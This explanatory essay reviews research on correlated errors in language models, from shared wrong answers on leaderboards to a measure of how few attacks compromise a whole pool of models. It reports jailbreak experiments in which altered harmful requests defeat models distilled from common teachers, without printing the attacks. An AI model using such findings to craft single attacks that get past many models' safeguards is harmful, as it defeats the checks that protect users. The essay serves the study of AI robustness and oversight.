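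Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. To exclude this agreement, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They used published answers from two leaderboards, HELM and one run by Hugging Face. The table compares the average rate over all pairs of models with the rate expected if models picked among the wrong options at random.

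| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, random choice | Same wrong answer, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. But some pairs with no publicly known connection agreed almost completely on theirs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed.

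More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture. For two models from different companies, their HELM regression predicts 52% agreement on errors if both are one standard deviation less accurate than average, 60% if both are average, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate.

Part of this rise could come from better reasoning about the options. Suppose a question has three wrong options. Two weak models that choose among them at random agree a third of the time. Two stronger models that both rule out the least plausible option and choose at random between the other two agree half of the time, although neither has influenced the other. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

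They also simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% isn't an error rate.

### Agreement beyond what accuracy implies

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used all the questions and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, CAPA, is

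κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer when each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. For one question, that means multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding the products. The chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and each question has n options, it is

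p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(n − 1).

A κ of 0 means that two models agree no more often than by chance, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose two models answer questions with ten options, and each gives the correct option an average probability of 0.6. Their chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/9, or about 0.38. If they actually agree at a rate of 0.50, κ is about 0.20. Two stronger models with an average of 0.8 have a chance agreement of 0.64, so they would need to agree at a rate of about 0.72 for a similar κ.

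Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and calculated each model's average κ with models in the same band from other developers. Leaving out models from the same developer kept direct copying within a company from inflating the result. On two sets of difficult questions, κ rose strongly with accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and an early comparison suggested that unusual architectures may not be enough to avoid this trend.

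Abe and colleagues' best image classifiers agreed closely in part because they made so few errors. Both language-model studies were designed to remove that effect and still found that errors become more alike as models improve. However, CAPA's chance level assumes that an independent model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options, so the objection about tempting wrong answers applies here too.

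### Are the questions just hard?

Models can also fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard, and two models are each right on 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. If their answers were independent across the whole test, they would be both right or both wrong on 52% of questions. But if their answers are independent within each half, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones, which is 70% overall, and the extra 18 points come entirely from the difference in difficulty.

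*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) re-analysed both leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each item its own difficulty. The unexplained correlation between models shrank substantially, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

Correcting for question difficulty may remove some real shared error, because difficulty has to be estimated from the same models' answers. If every model in the pool shares a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost uncorrelated, but adding other companies' models raised the estimated correlation among OpenAI's. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible notion of difficulty can account for any pattern of agreement, so researchers can't determine from the data alone how much of the agreement to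 count as shared error.

Jo and colleagues leave open whether the models in HELM share errors beyond what question difficulty explains. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters that matched their origins better than their skills, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some shared structure is real. Goel and colleagues had checked difficulty in a simpler way and found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

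This dispute is about why models fail together, but shared failures affect someone who relies on several models in the same way whether the cause is a hard question or a common flaw in training. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the effect on voting. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

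*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If k models have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about

k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

independent ones. For the nine language models in the study, r was 0.391, so they were worth about 2.2. Five were already worth about 2.0, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth less than 2.6.

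### Counting the attacks needed to compromise a pool

None of these studies attacked the models, so they measured shared errors but not shared weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure of shared weakness that applies to any pool. For one input,

systemic adversarial robustness = (smallest number of attacks that together compromise a chosen share of the pool) / (number of models in the pool).

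An attack is one altered version of the input, within the perturbation budget. A model counts as compromised if at least one of the chosen attacks works on it. A low value means a few attacks are enough, so the models share weaknesses.

The next table describes an invented pool of six models, for which only three attacks exist.

| Attack | Models it compromises |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| B | 1, 2 and 3 |
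| C | 4, 5 and 6 |

B and C together compromise all six models, so the systemic robustness for the whole pool is 2/6, or 0.33. If the chosen share is two thirds of the pool, A is enough, and the value is 1/6, or 0.17. In another pool, where each attack works on only one model, the values would be 1.00 and 0.67. Testing the models one at a time would give those in both pools the same score, because every model can be fooled.

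Unlike the transfer rates inside DVERGE ensembles, this measure accounts for an attacker who searches for a single perturbation that works on many models.

The measure is 1 by definition if no set of attacks reaches the chosen share, so a pool that nobody can attack gets the same score as one whose models are all easy to fool in different ways. The lowest possible value also depends on the size of the pool, since at least one attack is needed. It is 0.17 for six models and 0.125 for eight.

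The smallest set of attacks is usually too hard to find exactly. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead look for one attack that compromises as many models as possible, remove those models, and repeat with the rest. In the invented pool, this procedure would start with A, then need B for model 1 and C for model 6, so it would end up with three attacks when two are enough.

The estimates are therefore upper bounds. They also depend on how good the attack is, because a better one might find a perturbation that compromises more models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove only a loose limit on the error. Even with a perfect search at each step, the estimate for compromising all six models in a pool could be up to 2.8 times the true value.

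### Pools of digit classifiers

The first test of the measure used three pools of 20 classifiers each, all trained on MNIST. In the least diverse pool, all the networks had the same simple design and differed only in their random starting weights. The second pool also varied the training data and settings. The third varied the design as well, and 16 of its members were convolutional networks, a type better suited to images.

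| Pool | What differs between the models | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | Starting weights | 98.0% |
| Medium diversity | Starting weights, training data and settings | 98.3% |
| High diversity | All of these and the network design | 99.2% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.05, the most diverse pool took substantially more attacks to compromise than the others, and it kept an advantage at larger budgets. This pool, which had the fewest shared weaknesses, also had the highest clean accuracy.

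But this doesn't show that diversity caused either advantage. The third pool made fewer than half as many mistakes as the first, and it consisted mostly of a different kind of network. If convolutional networks are individually harder to fool, fooling the third pool would take more attacks even if its members shared every weakness. A fairer comparison would match the pools on clean accuracy and on the robustness of their individual models.

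A second experiment avoids some of these problems by following the same models over time. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a larger network, the teacher, to 99.5% accuracy on MNIST. They used it to label 240,000 more images of digits, then continued training the 20 models in the diverse pool on those labels. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

As distillation went on, the number of attacks needed to compromise 85% of the pool fell substantially, while the success rate of attacks on single models hardly changed. The network designs stayed the same, so they can't explain the drop. Learning from a common teacher seems to have given the models shared weaknesses, which testing one model at a time would not have revealed.

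### Language models trained on the same teacher

Developers often distil language models from a few leading ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues studied two teachers, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They built one pool of six models, five of them from the Qwen family, and a more varied pool of eight models from five developers. They compared each pool before distillation, after training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and after further training on Claude's.

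The attacks here were altered versions of 100 harmful requests. A model counted as compromised if another model judged its reply harmful. The table shows the average number of attacks needed per request.

| Pool | Share to compromise | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | All | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Six models | Half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
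| Eight models | All | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Eight models | Half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

(The paper is inconsistent about some details. It gives the Claude version as 4.5 in places, and names two different sources for the requests.)

Training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs lowered the number needed for all members by 6% in the smaller pool and 25% in the larger one. Further training on Claude's outputs lowered it by another 44% in the smaller pool and 6% in the larger one. Neither teacher was consistently worse for the pool. The Claude training always came second, so its effect also includes the effect of training for longer.

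The number of attacks needed to compromise half of the smaller pool had little room to fall, because it started at 1.22 and can't go below one for requests that need an attack. After both rounds of training, a single attack was almost always enough to compromise three of the six models.

The number can fall without the models' weaknesses becoming more alike. Suppose one attack compromises five of the six models and the sixth withstands every attack. Under the definition, the pool scores 1, as if it needed six attacks. If training then weakens the sixth model so that a second attack compromises it, the number falls from six to two, although no two models have gained a shared weakness.

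Training can also make a model more willing to answer unmodified harmful requests. Such a model counts as compromised without any attack, which again lowers the number. This may matter for the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, since the paper describes the originals in one of its pools as base models with no safety training.

To separate shared weaknesses from individual ones, we need to compare the count with the robustness of single models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did this in a third pool, of ten small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Systemic robustness for 85% of the pool fell by 15.0%, while individual robustness, the share of attacks that a single model withstands, fell by 5.3%. The drop in systemic robustness also became significant earlier, after 0.05 of a pass through the training data, compared with 0.15 for individual robustness.

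The two percentages describe different quantities, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure how much more the models have in common. Weaker individual models would explain part of the systemic drop. Still, the result agrees with the MNIST experiment, in which single-model scores barely changed. The trend in the larger language-model pools also appeared with other attack methods. Training each model on a different teacher of similar quality would be a useful control. If the number of attacks fell just as much, a common teacher could not be the cause.

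We also can't tell from the language-model results whether models can gain or lose shared weaknesses without losing accuracy. Those results are counts of harmful replies, and a model's accuracy on ordinary questions could have changed during distillation without affecting them. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary questions, but not under attack. To connect accuracy with shared weaknesses, researchers would have to follow a single pool through training and record its clean accuracy, its shared errors and the number of attacks needed to compromise it.
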